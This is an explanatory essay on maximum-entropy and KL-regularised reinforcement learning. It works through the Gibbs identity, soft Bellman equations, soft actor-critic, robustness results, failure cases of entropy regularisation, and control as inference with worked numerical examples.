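# Utility, reward and surprisal: maximum-entropy and KL-regularised objectives in reinforcement learning

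## Utility, reward, surprisal and the formula they share

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number it receives after each action. Many methods combine reward with a second term. Maximum-entropy methods add a bonus for keeping choices random, and KL-regularised methods subtract a penalty for departing from a default way of acting. Both terms come from information theory, and researchers in economics, control theory and neuroscience have proposed objectives of much the same form.

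The formula that utility, reward and surprisal share raises the question of whether what an agent wants is separate from what it expects, or whether both can be written as probabilities. Classical decision theory keeps them separate, using probabilities for beliefs and utilities or returns for desires. But an expected value is a sum of probabilities multiplied by values, and it is linear in both factors. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, use this symmetry to move content from one factor to the other without changing the agent's preferences. People disagree about what such a move means, but the mathematics is short and uncontroversial.

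### Expected utility

A lottery is a list of outcomes x with a probability p(x) for each. Its expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities:

E_p[u] = Σ p(x)·u(x)

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent chooses as if it maximised such an average exactly when its preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
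- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them it prefers.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the independence axiom with fruit. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one with the same odds that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. This is the axiom that objectives with an entropy term put in doubt.

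The theorem determines utility only up to a positive affine transformation, so if u represents the agent's preferences, a·u + b does too for any a > 0 and any b. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 describe the same agent as utilities of 10, 15 and 20. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but ratios of utility differences reflect the agent's preferences. In this example, the middle utility is halfway between the other two on both scales, so the agent is indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and a fair coin flip between the other two.

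### When return is a utility

Reinforcement learning deals with sequences of choices. At each step the environment is in some state s, and the agent draws an action a from its policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. The resulting sequence is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with a discount γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later ones:

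G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Three rewards of 1 with γ = 0.9 make a return of 2.71.

Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward. Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions an agent's preferences must meet for this to be true. They start from preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are whole histories of observations and actions. The four axioms already give each history a utility, and the reward for a step can always be defined as the resulting change in utility. This makes the hypothesis trivially true, but the reward at each step may then depend on everything that came before, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

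What practitioners want is a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step. For this Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Put the same step t in front of two histories, and the strength of the agent's preference between them must shrink by a factor γ(t), which may depend on t but not on the histories. If γ(t) = 1 the agent has no preference over which of two equally likely histories the extra step delays, even when one of them is far better. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some utility obeys

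u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

Unrolling the right-hand side gives the discounted return. Return is therefore a utility over trajectories under exactly these conditions, with a discount that may vary from step to step. Rewards are unique up to a positive scale factor, but we can no longer add a constant to them, because a bonus at every step would favour long histories over short ones.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. In one example, the agent visits two states, has the same two actions in each, and the designer accepts exactly those policies that take different actions in the two states. A reward that made both acceptable policies optimal would make both actions optimal in each state, so the policies that repeat one action would be optimal too. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure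 to the fifth axiom, because the worth of an action in the second state depends on what the agent did in the first. Including the earlier action in the state fixes this. I don't think the result refutes the reward hypothesis, but it shows that whether return is utility depends on how the world is described.

### Surprisal, entropy and divergence

Suppose tomorrow's weather follows a distribution p, but a forecaster uses a distribution q that makes sunshine slightly too probable. The surprisal of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

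| | p | surprisal under p | q | surprisal under q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.70 | 0.357 |
| Cloud | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| Rain | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.10 | 2.303 |

An outcome that is certain has surprisal zero, and an impossible one has infinite surprisal. Because the probabilities of independent events multiply, their surprisals add. People also add up rewards, which is one reason to compare reward with surprisal.

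The entropy H(p) is the average surprisal of outcomes drawn from p. In this example it is 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.5 × 1.386 = 1.040 nats. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and greatest when all outcomes are equally likely. For three outcomes, the maximum is log 3 = 1.099 nats.

The cross-entropy of p and q is the forecaster's average surprisal when the weather actually comes from p. It equals 0.5 × 0.357 + 0.25 × 1.609 + 0.25 × 2.303 = 1.156 nats. The excess over the entropy, 0.117 nats, is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

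KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x)·log(p(x)/q(x))

Swapping the arguments gives a different value, KL(q‖p) = 0.099. KL(p‖q) is infinite if q gives probability zero to something that can happen under p. It is never negative, because it is minus the average of log(q/p) under p. Since the logarithm is concave, that average is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p, which is at most log 1 = 0. The divergence is zero only if p = q.

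If q is the uniform distribution over n outcomes, KL(p‖q) is log n − H(p). Penalising divergence from a uniform default is therefore equivalent, up to a constant, to rewarding entropy, which is why maximum-entropy and KL-regularised reinforcement learning share most of their theory.

### The Gibbs identity

Now let an agent choose a distribution p over options with utilities u(x), starting from a reference distribution p0. It receives expected utility and pays for divergence:

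E_p[u] − τ·KL(p‖p0)

The temperature τ > 0 is the exchange rate between one nat of information and one unit of utility. Write Z for the average of exp(u/τ) under p0, and define p*(x) = p0(x)·exp(u(x)/τ)/Z. This p* is a proper distribution, since dividing by Z makes it sum to one. Then:

1. Taking logarithms in the definition of p* gives u(x) = τ log Z + τ log(p*(x)/p0(x)).
2. Putting this into the objective cancels p0 and leaves E_p[u] − τ·KL(p‖p0) = τ log Z − τ·KL(p‖p*).
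3. The first term does not depend on p and the divergence is never negative, so the maximum is τ log Z, and p = p* alone attains it.

The second line shows that the optimum is p* and that every other choice falls short of the maximum value by exactly τ times its divergence from p*.

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) proves the result the same way with τ = 1. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (Singh, Wongso and colleagues, 2025) traces the finite case to an exercise in Solomon Kullback's 1959 book and the general case to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan in 1976, with a rediscovery in statistics in 1988. It also states the one condition the result needs, that Z be finite. This always holds with finitely many options but can fail with infinitely many. Suppose option n has utility n and reference probability 2⁻ⁿ.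 At τ = 1, picking option n for certain gains n with a KL penalty of only 0.693n. The difference grows without limit as n increases, so there is no best choice. Z becomes finite once τ exceeds 1/log 2, about 1.44.

Bayesian inference is the special case in which x ranges over hypotheses, p0 is the prior, τ = 1 and u(x) is the log-likelihood of the data under x. Then p* is the posterior and log Z is the log-probability of the data, or log-evidence. The algebra is the same whether u represents a utility or a log-likelihood.

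Affine changes to u have different effects here than in the classical theorem. Adding a constant to u adds it to the optimal value and leaves p* unchanged. Multiplying u by a positive factor changes p* unless τ is multiplied by the same factor. The agent's choices depend on u and τ only through the ratio u/τ, so fixing τ also fixes the unit of utility.

### Three options, worked through

Let three options have utilities 0, 1 and 2, with a uniform reference and τ = 1. The weights exp(u) are 1, 2.718 and 7.389, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each weight by the sum gives p* = (0.090, 0.245, 0.665). An option with one more unit of utility than another is e times as probable.

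The expected utility of p* is 0.245 + 2 × 0.665 = 1.575. Its entropy is 0.832 nats, so its divergence from the uniform reference is 1.099 − 0.832 = 0.266 after rounding. The optimal value is 1.575 − 0.266 = 1.309, which agrees with τ log Z = log(11.107/3).

Always taking the best option earns 2 but incurs a KL penalty of log 3, for a net value of 0.901. Staying with the reference earns 1 with no penalty. These values fall short of the optimal 1.309 by 0.408 and 0.309, which are the two policies' divergences from p*, as line 2 of the proof implies.

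The temperature decides how far the agent moves from the reference:

| τ | p*(0), p*(1), p*(2) | expected utility | entropy | KL from reference | optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000, 0.000, 1.000 | 2.000 | 0.000 | 1.098 | 1.890 |
| 0.5 | 0.016, 0.117, 0.867 | 1.851 | 0.441 | 0.658 | 1.522 |
| 1 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 1.575 | 0.832 | 0.266 | 1.309 |
| 10 | 0.301, 0.332, 0.367 | 1.067 | 1.095 | 0.003 | 1.033 |

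As τ → 0, the penalty for departing from the reference p0 vanishes, p* concentrates on the best option, and the optimal value rises to the maximum utility, 2. This is ordinary expected-utility maximisation. The best option must have some probability under p0, because an option with zero probability there keeps zero probability at every temperature. If several options tie for best and p0 is uniform, the limit spreads evenly over them, as Ortega and Braun (2011) show in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*. As τ → ∞, the penalty dominates, p* returns to p0, and the optimal value falls to the average utility under p0, 1.

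One can also read the temperature as the result of a fixed limit on the divergence. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) treats it as a multiplier that one tunes until the divergence meets this limit. With a limit of 0.266 nats, an agent can reach an expected utility of at most 1.575.

The example also shows the difference between two objectives that are easy to confuse. Rosas and colleagues turn any utility into a distribution, q(x) = exp(u(x))/Σ exp(u), and rewrite expected utility as a constant minus the cross-entropy of p and q. In the example, q equals p* at τ = 1, and the constant is log 11.107 = 2.408. An agent that minimises this cross-entropy puts all its probability on the third option, where the cross-entropy is 0.408 and the expected utility is 2. An agent that minimises KL(p‖q) matches q and gets an expected utility of 1.575. The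 two objectives differ by the entropy of p. Adding this entropy term turns an expected-utility maximiser into an agent that samples from p*. Writing utility as a log-probability does not add the term, so the term needs its own justification.

### Five readings of one formula

Five views supply five justifications.

- Reward is the goal and entropy helps the agent to learn it: Gottwald and Braun note that designers add the term to encourage exploration and to discourage overly deterministic policies, and over many steps it leads to the soft Bellman equation.
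- Reward is the log-probability of success: in control as inference, the agent conditions a probabilistic model on the event that it succeeds, and reads off its actions from the result.
- Utility is the goal and information has a price: for Ortega and Braun (2011), the KL term measures the resources an agent spends in moving from its default behaviour to a better choice.
- Utility is itself a log-probability: Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, require rewards to be real-valued, additive and higher for more probable events, and derive that reward must be negative surprisal, up to a choice of unit.
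- Goals are expected observations: in active inference, a theory from neuroscience, what the agent wants is a distribution over what it will observe, and it acts to bring those observations about.

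## The view that reward is the goal and entropy helps to learn it

Engineers usually add an entropy or KL term to reward because it helps the agent learn to get a high return, not because they think the agent should value randomness. An agent that settles on one action early stops gathering evidence about the others, while a random policy keeps trying them. A policy that spreads its probability over several good actions also has alternatives when one of them stops working. If these benefits are the only reason for the term, the designer can shrink it as learning proceeds or replace it with another that works better.

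### The maximum-entropy objective and the soft Bellman equations

The maximum-entropy objective adds the policy's entropy to the reward at every step:

J(π) = E_π[ Σ γᵗ·( r(sₜ, aₜ) + τ·H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, solves it by working backwards from the last step. He arrives there through a variable that marks each step as optimal, but with finitely many actions the Gibbs identity is enough:

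1. At the last step the agent maximises E_π[r] + τ·H(π). This is the Gibbs problem with a weight of 1 on every action in place of the reference probabilities. The best policy is proportional to exp(r/τ), and its value is τ log Σ exp(r/τ).
2. One step earlier, an action brings its own reward plus the discounted average value of the state it leads to. Call this sum Q. The agent now maximises E_π[Q] + τ·H(π), which is the same problem with Q in place of r.
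3. Repeating the argument back to the first step gives the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)]

V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ)

The classical Bellman equation instead has V(s) = max Q(s,a). With n actions, the soft value exceeds this maximum by at most τ log n, so the soft equation reduces to the classical one as τ → 0. The soft equation still takes the ordinary average over next states, because Levine lets the agent choose its actions but holds the environment's response to them fixed.

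KL-regularised reinforcement learning subtracts τ·KL(π‖π0) at each step instead of adding entropy. The equation for Q stays as it is, and the reference policy enters the other two:

V(s) = τ log Σ π0(a|s)·exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

π(a|s) = π0(a|s)·exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ)

Levine notes that the reward can also include the reference policy π0. A KL-regularised agent with reward r behaves exactly like a maximum-entropy agent with reward r + τ log π0(a|s).

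Some algorithms reset the reference to the current policy after every update. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, finds this improvement step in relative entropy policy search, maximum a posteriori policy optimisation and policy mirror descent. Here the KL term limits how far the policy moves in one update without changing where it ends up. If the policy in the earlier example, with three options of utilities 0, 1 and 2, starts uniform and τ = 1, each update multiplies each option's probability by exp(u) and renormalises. Ten updates therefore have the same effect as one update at τ = 0.1, and the agent takes the best option almost every time.

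### Why the backup still converges

An algorithm can solve the soft equations by guessing Q, computing V from it, computing a new Q from V, and repeating. Suppose two guesses differ by at most ε at every state and action. For any fixed policy, the entropy is the same under both guesses, so E_π[Q] + τ·H(π) differs by at most ε. Its maximum over policies, V, therefore also differs by at most ε, and the discount reduces the difference between the new Qs to at most γε. With γ = 0.9, fifty rounds reduce an error of 10 to at most about 0.05.

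The only fact about entropy that this argument uses is that it depends on the policy alone. *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) builds a general theory on this fact. It replaces the entropy term with any strongly convex penalty Ω on the action probabilities and defines V as the maximum of E_π[Q] − Ω(π) over π.

The choice of penalty changes the policy. If Ω is the sum of the squared probabilities, the best policy for utilities 0, 1 and 2 is (0, 0.25, 0.75). The worst option gets zero probability, which never happens with entropy at a positive temperature. If the regulariser is a tool, we can pick whichever one suits the task, but anyone who thinks that entropy belongs in the goal has to explain why it should be entropy rather than another penalty.

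### Soft actor-critic

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm based on the soft Bellman equations for continuous control, such as setting the torques of a robot's joints. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) added automatic tuning of the temperature and tests on robots.

In SAC, one neural network, the critic, estimates Q. Another, the actor, outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions, which SAC then squashes into the allowed range. The critic learns to predict the reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state, and the actor learns to reduce its KL divergence from the distribution proportional to exp(Q/τ). Both learn from stored data, including data from earlier policies, so SAC needs fewer new trials than methods that discard old data. SAC trains two critics and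 uses the lower estimate because a single critic tends to overestimate the value of actions. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that an exact version with finitely many actions converges to the best policy that the actor can represent, but their proof does not cover neural networks.

The temperature is difficult to set by hand because its effect depends on the size of the rewards, which varies between tasks and changes as the agent improves. SAC therefore starts from a different problem: maximise expected return, subject to the policy's average entropy staying at or above a target. The temperature becomes the multiplier on this constraint, and SAC adjusts it by gradient descent on

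τ·(average entropy − target)

When entropy is above the target, τ falls, and when it is below, τ rises. The target applies to entropy averaged over states, so the policy can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random elsewhere.

This formulation fits the tool view well because the objective is return alone, and entropy appears only as a constraint that the designer imposes. Haarnoja and colleagues also evaluated SAC without randomness, using the mean action of its policy.

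In 2018, Haarnoja and colleagues compared SAC with four other algorithms on simulated control tasks, training each five times. SAC did about as well as the others on the easier tasks and much better on the harder ones, where deep deterministic policy gradient made no progress with a four-legged ant or a humanoid. A small four-legged robot learned to walk in 160,000 steps, or about two hours of experience. Although it trained only on flat ground, it could then walk on a slope, push through wooden blocks and go down stairs. Haarnoja and colleagues credit entropy maximisation for this, but they report no comparison with a robot trained without it. A three-fingered robot hand learned to turn a valve in 3 hours when it received the valve's position directly, compared with 7.4 hours in earlier work using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that learns only from fresh data.

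### Future entropy and the length of an episode

PPO and several related methods also use an entropy bonus, but only for the current choice. The bonus makes the policy more random in the states it visits, while the estimates of future value include only rewards. A maximum-entropy agent also includes future entropy in its estimates, so it favours actions that lead to states where it can act randomly without losing much reward.

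An example with two actions shows the difference. "Stay" gives a reward of −0.5 and returns the agent to the same state, while "exit" gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. Here τ = 1 and rewards are not discounted.

For the maximum-entropy agent, Q(stay) = −0.5 + V, so the policy equation gives π(stay) = exp(−0.5 + V − V) = exp(−0.5) = 0.607. For the KL agent with a uniform reference, V cancels in the same way, so π(stay) = 0.5 × exp(−0.5) = 0.303. An agent with a one-step bonus values staying at −0.5 plus the expected reward from any further stays. Its probability of staying, p, solves p/(1 − p) = exp(−0.5/(1 − p)).

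| Agent | probability of staying | average number of stays | average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy | 0.607 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| One-step entropy bonus | 0.323 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| KL, uniform reference | 0.303 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Classical | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum-entropy agent stays longer because each extra decision can add up to log 2 = 0.693 nats of entropy, which is more than the 0.5 in reward it loses by staying. The KL agent gets no such bonus, since its penalty at each decision is at best zero. With a uniform reference, the two objectives differ by a constant τ log n at each step, so the total difference depends on the number of steps. Rosas and colleagues state that a uniform reference reduces the soft Bellman equation to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The stay-or-exit agents show that this holds only if the policy cannot change the episode's length or the designer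 subtracts τ log n from the reward at each step.

The number of actions matters in the same way. Suppose there is a second button that also means "stay" and has the same penalty of 0.5. By choosing between the two stay buttons with equal probability, the maximum-entropy agent gains 0.693 in entropy and loses 0.5, a net gain of 0.193 per step forever. Its value is therefore infinite, and the soft Bellman equations have no finite solution. If the KL agent's reference policy splits its old probability of staying between the two buttons, the agent still stays with a total probability of 0.303.

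### Continuous actions

When actions are continuous, a policy is a probability density, and its entropy depends on the units and coordinates used to describe the actions. Suppose a controller can set a wheel's speed anywhere between 0 and 1, and every speed earns the same reward. The maximum-entropy policy is uniform over speed, so it chooses a speed above 0.707 about 29% of the time. If the designer instead describes the same actions by the wheel's kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of its speed, the maximum-entropy policy is uniform over energy and chooses those speeds half the time.

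Unlike differential entropy, KL divergence does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies the densities of the policy and the reference by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio π/π0. Maximising entropy over a continuous range in effect adopts a uniform reference in whatever coordinates the designer used, and a KL term makes the choice of reference explicit.

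SAC's actor draws from an unbounded Gaussian and then applies tanh, which squashes each action dimension into the range from −1 to 1. Haarnoja and colleagues chose to measure entropy after the squashing, which adds a correction of log(1 − tanh²) for each dimension. Their standard target is −1 nat per dimension. Entropy can be negative here because a density can exceed 1. A uniform distribution over an interval of length 0.37, about 18% of the range, has an entropy of −1 nat.

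### Robustness to changed rewards

Another argument for entropy is that it protects the agent against errors in its model of the task. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that maximum-entropy training maximises a lower bound on the return under certain disturbances to the environment's dynamics or to the reward. This bound may be far from the true worst-case return, so the strength of the protection varies from task to task.

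*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) and *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) connect regularised policies to a game against an opponent who changes the rewards. This result for changed rewards is exact, and the Gibbs identity gives a short proof of it for the KL penalty.

Let an adversary who knows the policy subtract an amount Δ(s,a) from each reward. A negative Δ adds to the reward. In every state the adversary must respect a budget:

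Σ π0(a|s)·exp(Δ(s,a)/τ) ≤ 1

1. Put Δ in place of u in the Gibbs identity. For any policy π, E_π[Δ] − τ·KL(π‖π0) is at most τ log Σ π0·exp(Δ/τ), which the budget keeps at or below zero.
2. The average loss E_π[Δ] is therefore at most τ·KL(π‖π0).
3. The choice Δ = τ log(π/π0) meets the budget exactly and causes a loss of τ·KL(π‖π0), so the adversary can reach this limit.

The KL-regularised objective is thus a policy's worst-case return, and the policy that maximises it does best against this adversary. The budget applies to each state separately, so the result extends from one step to whole trajectories.

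The worst change lowers the reward for actions that the policy makes more probable than the reference does, and raises it for the others. In the three-option example at τ = 1, the worst change for the optimal policy gives every option a reward of 1.309, so the agent would gain nothing by switching.

The equivalence is exact, but it does not show that the protection is useful. The temperature and the reference determine which changes the adversary can make, and designers usually choose both for other reasons. If those changes never happen, the agent gives up return without benefiting from the protection.

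### Where entropy misleads the agent

That loss of reward can be large. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes a small problem in which the maximum-entropy agent prefers the worse of two states. Actions range from −1 to 1. From the starting state, half of this range leads to a good state and half to a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The discount is 0.99 and τ = 1.

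An ordinary agent goes to the good state and collects a reward of 1. To collect it, the agent must keep its action within a tenth of the range, and a uniform distribution over that window has an entropy of log 0.2 = −1.609. In the bad state the agent can act uniformly at random, with an entropy of log 2 = 0.693. After discounting, the soft value of the good branch is −0.603, lower than the bad branch's −0.304.

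The adversarial interpretation gives the same ranking. Against a uniform reference, a policy confined to a tenth of the range loses log 10 = 2.303 in the worst case, so its reward of 1 becomes −1.303, which is below −1. The agent avoids the good state to guard against a reduction in reward that there is no reason to expect. A better reference removes the problem. If it puts half its probability on the narrow window in the good state, the penalty falls to log 2 = 0.693 and the good state is worth 0.307.

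Lowering the temperature also helps in this case, since the preference reverses once τ drops below about 0.87. But Zhang and colleagues prove that for any τ, some reward in the bad state recreates the failure. They also prove a general theorem for tasks with continuous actions. At any chosen state, a designer can insert intermediate states in which some actions continue the original task and the rest lead to a dead end. By adjusting the widths of the two sets of actions and the reward at the dead end, the designer can make the maximum-entropy policy at the chosen state follow any distribution, without changing the policy that maximises return. If the designer does this at every state, the maximum-entropy agent performs as badly as the worst policy in the original task. More data or better exploration would not help, because the theorem concerns the optimum. The theorem does not establish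 how often real tasks have this structure.

Zhang and colleagues looked for it by training SAC and PPO in six simulated environments, with five random seeds each. They set SAC's temperature to 0.2 and trained PPO without an entropy bonus.

| Environment | Task | Better algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | follow a path at high speed | PPO |
| Quadrotor | follow a path by setting four rotor speeds | PPO |
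| Opencat | walk with a four-legged robot | PPO |
| Acrobot | swing up and balance a two-link arm | SAC |
| Obstacle2D | reach a goal behind a wall | SAC |
| Hopper | hop forward on one leg | SAC |

SAC learned to fly a simplified quadrotor with two controls but always failed with the realistic version. Automatic tuning of the temperature improved SAC in some of the environments where it struggled, but SAC still did not outperform PPO there. In the obstacle task, PPO got stuck in front of the wall, where it had already earned some reward for getting closer to the goal, while SAC found a way around the wall.

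SAC and PPO differ in much more than their entropy terms, so these comparisons alone cannot identify the cause. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment within SAC, in which Zhang and colleagues trained a second critic on the same data without the entropy term. When the vehicle was about to leave its path, the ordinary critic rated steering further away more highly, while the second critic gave its highest ratings to a small set of actions that would brake and steer back. Using the second critic's values in SAC wherever the two disagreed strongly mostly corrected its behaviour in the vehicle and quadrotor tasks. Zhang and colleagues offer this as a diagnosis, not a practical algorithm, because comparing the two critics across the whole action range is unrealistic when actions have many dimensions.

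Part of the trouble in the small problem comes from SAC's Gaussian policy. The exact maximum-entropy optimum enters the bad state about 57% of the time, but SAC almost always went there. A Gaussian has a single peak, so it cannot divide its probability evenly between two separate regions. It must also be narrower than the safe window to avoid the −20 penalty, which lowers its entropy further. Under the policies SAC learned, the good branch had a value of −1.696 and the bad branch −0.485.

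Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to remove this limit in *FLAG*. They keep the maximum-entropy objective but replace the Gaussian with a flow, a network that transforms random noise into actions and can represent several peaks. To improve the policy, they sample actions close to one the flow has produced, weight them by their estimated value, and train the flow towards the weighted average. In a test with four equally good targets, their method learned to head for all four with only two sampled actions per update, whereas the comparison methods failed with eight or fewer. A flow could also reproduce the exact optimum in the problem of Zhang and colleagues, but that optimum still favours the bad state.

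## The view that reward is the log-probability of success

In control as inference, the agent conditions on its own success, and the entropy term follows from Bayes' rule rather than being added to encourage exploration.

### The optimality variable

Levine attaches a binary variable O to every step. O = 1 means that the step counts as a success, and the reward sets its probability:

p(O=1|s,a) = exp(r(s,a)/τ)

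A reward of zero means that success is certain, and at τ = 1 a reward of −0.693 means that its probability is one half. No reward can be positive, because a probability cannot exceed 1. A designer can ensure this by subtracting the largest possible reward, c, from every reward. If all episodes have T steps, this shift multiplies every trajectory's probability of success by exp(−cT/τ), a common factor that cancels in the next calculation. If the agent can end the episode early, the shift changes the task.

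Conditioning on success at every step takes three lines:

1. Before it learns anything about success, the agent acts from the reference policy π0. A trajectory then has prior probability p0(trajectory) = p(s₁)·Π π0(a|s)·p(s′|s,a).
2. Given the trajectory, the steps succeed independently. The probability that they all succeed is the product of the terms exp(r/τ), which is exp(G/τ), where G is the undiscounted return.
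3. By Bayes' rule, p(trajectory | all O=1) = p0(trajectory)·exp(G/τ)/Z, where Z is the overall probability of success.

This is the Gibbs distribution with trajectories as the options. One could sample from it by letting the agent act out of habit many times and discarding every run with a failed step. In the earlier example, the utilities 0, 1 and 2 can be shifted to −2, −1 and 0. If the agent then tries each option 1,000 times at τ = 1, about 135, 368 and 1,000 runs succeed. Their shares of all successful runs are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, the same as before. The overall probability of success is 0.501, and its logarithm, −0.691, is the earlier optimal value of 1.309 minus the shift of 2.

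To get a policy, Levine works backwards to compute β(s,a), the probability that every step from now on succeeds if the agent takes action a in state s. Averaging β(s,a) over actions drawn from π0 gives β(s), and the policy is π0(a|s)·β(s,a)/β(s). With deterministic dynamics, τ log β satisfies the soft Bellman equations exactly.

### Linearly solvable control

The connection between control and inference is much older than reinforcement learning with neural networks. Levine traces it to Rudolf Kalman, who showed in 1960 that an algorithm for estimating the state of a linear system also solves control problems with quadratic costs. In 2006 Emanuel Todorov described a larger class of problems, in which the agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly. It receives r(s) and pays τ times the KL divergence from the passive dynamics p0(s′|s), which say how the system moves if left alone.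 Writing z(s) = exp(V(s)/τ) turns the Bellman equation into

z(s) = exp(r(s)/τ)·Σ p0(s′|s)·z(s′)

The equation is linear in z, hence the name "linearly solvable". Suppose a corridor has two cells followed by a goal, where z = 1. Without control, the system moves forward half the time. Otherwise it stays in the first cell if it is there, or moves back to the first from the second. Each step costs 1, and τ = 1. Solving the two linear equations gives z = 0.043 in the first cell and 0.192 in the second. The best controller moves forward with probability 0.816 from the first cell and 0.959 from the second.

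Hilbert Kappen's path-integral control treats a continuous-time version, in which the state diffuses randomly and the controller pushes against the noise. The value of a state is τ times the logarithm of the average of exp(G/τ) over uncontrolled random paths, so one can estimate it by simulation. Levine's 2018 tutorial expressed this and related work in one model with separate states and actions. That separation creates a difficulty that Todorov's problems avoid, because his agent can actually change the transition probabilities and is penalised for doing so.

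### Conditioning on luck

Suppose the agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 3 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing. The gamble has an expected reward of 0.3. At τ = 1, exact conditioning scores each action by log E[exp(r)], which is 1 for the sure reward and log(0.9 + 0.1·e³) ≈ 1.068 for the gamble, so it ranks the gamble higher.

The reason is that success is evidence about luck as well as about actions. If the agent gambles, conditioning on success raises the probability that it won from 0.1 to 0.1·e³/(0.9 + 0.1·e³) = 0.691, so the agent plans as if it could influence the outcome of the gamble.

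Lowering the temperature makes matters worse. With a uniform reference over the two actions:

| τ | score of gamble | posterior chance of winning | chance of gambling, exact conditioning | chance of gambling, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.597 | 0.332 | 0.450 | 0.413 |
| 1 | 1.068 | 0.691 | 0.517 | 0.332 |
| 0.5 | 1.860 | 0.978 | 0.848 | 0.198 |
| 0.1 | 2.770 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

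As τ → 0, exact conditioning scores every action by the best outcome that could follow it, not by its expected return. With deterministic dynamics, each action leads to only one next state, so conditioning on success cannot make a favourable transition more likely, and the last two columns would agree.

Levine points out the same fault in the backward recursion. For stochastic dynamics, the recursion gives Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + τ log E[exp(V(s′)/τ)], whereas the soft Bellman equation uses the plain average E[V(s′)]. One very good next state can therefore dominate Q(s,a) even if terrible ones are far more likely. Scoring outcomes this way amounts to using a risk-seeking exponential utility function.

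### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's repair uses variational inference, which approximates a posterior by the closest member of a chosen family of distributions. For any distribution q over trajectories,

log p(all O=1) ≥ E_q[log p(trajectory, all O=1) − log q(trajectory)]

and the two sides differ by the KL divergence of q from the posterior. Levine restricts q to trajectories that a real policy could produce:

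q(trajectory) = p(s₁)·Π π(a|s)·p(s′|s,a)

The terms for the starting state and the dynamics appear in both logarithms and cancel. After multiplication by τ, what remains is

E_π[Σ (r(s,a) − τ·KL(π(·|s)‖π0(·|s)))]

This is the KL-regularised objective. With a uniform reference and episodes of fixed length, it equals the maximum-entropy objective up to a constant. In the example, the gamble's score drops from 1.068 to its mean of 0.3. The difference, 0.768, is the KL divergence between the true odds (10 to 90) and the optimistic odds (69 to 31).

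Statisticians usually restrict the variational family because the true posterior is too hard to compute, and a richer family brings them closer to it. Here a richer family would make the policy worse. The restriction adds a fact that the original model leaves out, that the agent chooses its actions but not their random outcomes. Levine calls the step "a bit unsatisfying" before interpreting it as variational inference.

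Other researchers have changed the kind of inference instead. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, compare the calculations that people have called planning as inference. Some sum over all trajectories, some find the single most probable one, and some fix a sequence of actions in advance and average over the outcomes. They argue that planning is none of these, because it means choosing a policy that can respond to each state as it comes. Their version weights trajectories by exp(λG) and recovers expected return as λ → 0, but at λ = 1 it would still take the gamble. They conclude that the older types of inference are adequate only when the dynamics are nearly deterministic, and their tests on synthetic problems and planning-competition tasks support this. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes the same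 bias towards lucky transitions and a fix that adds an entropy correction to the variational objective.

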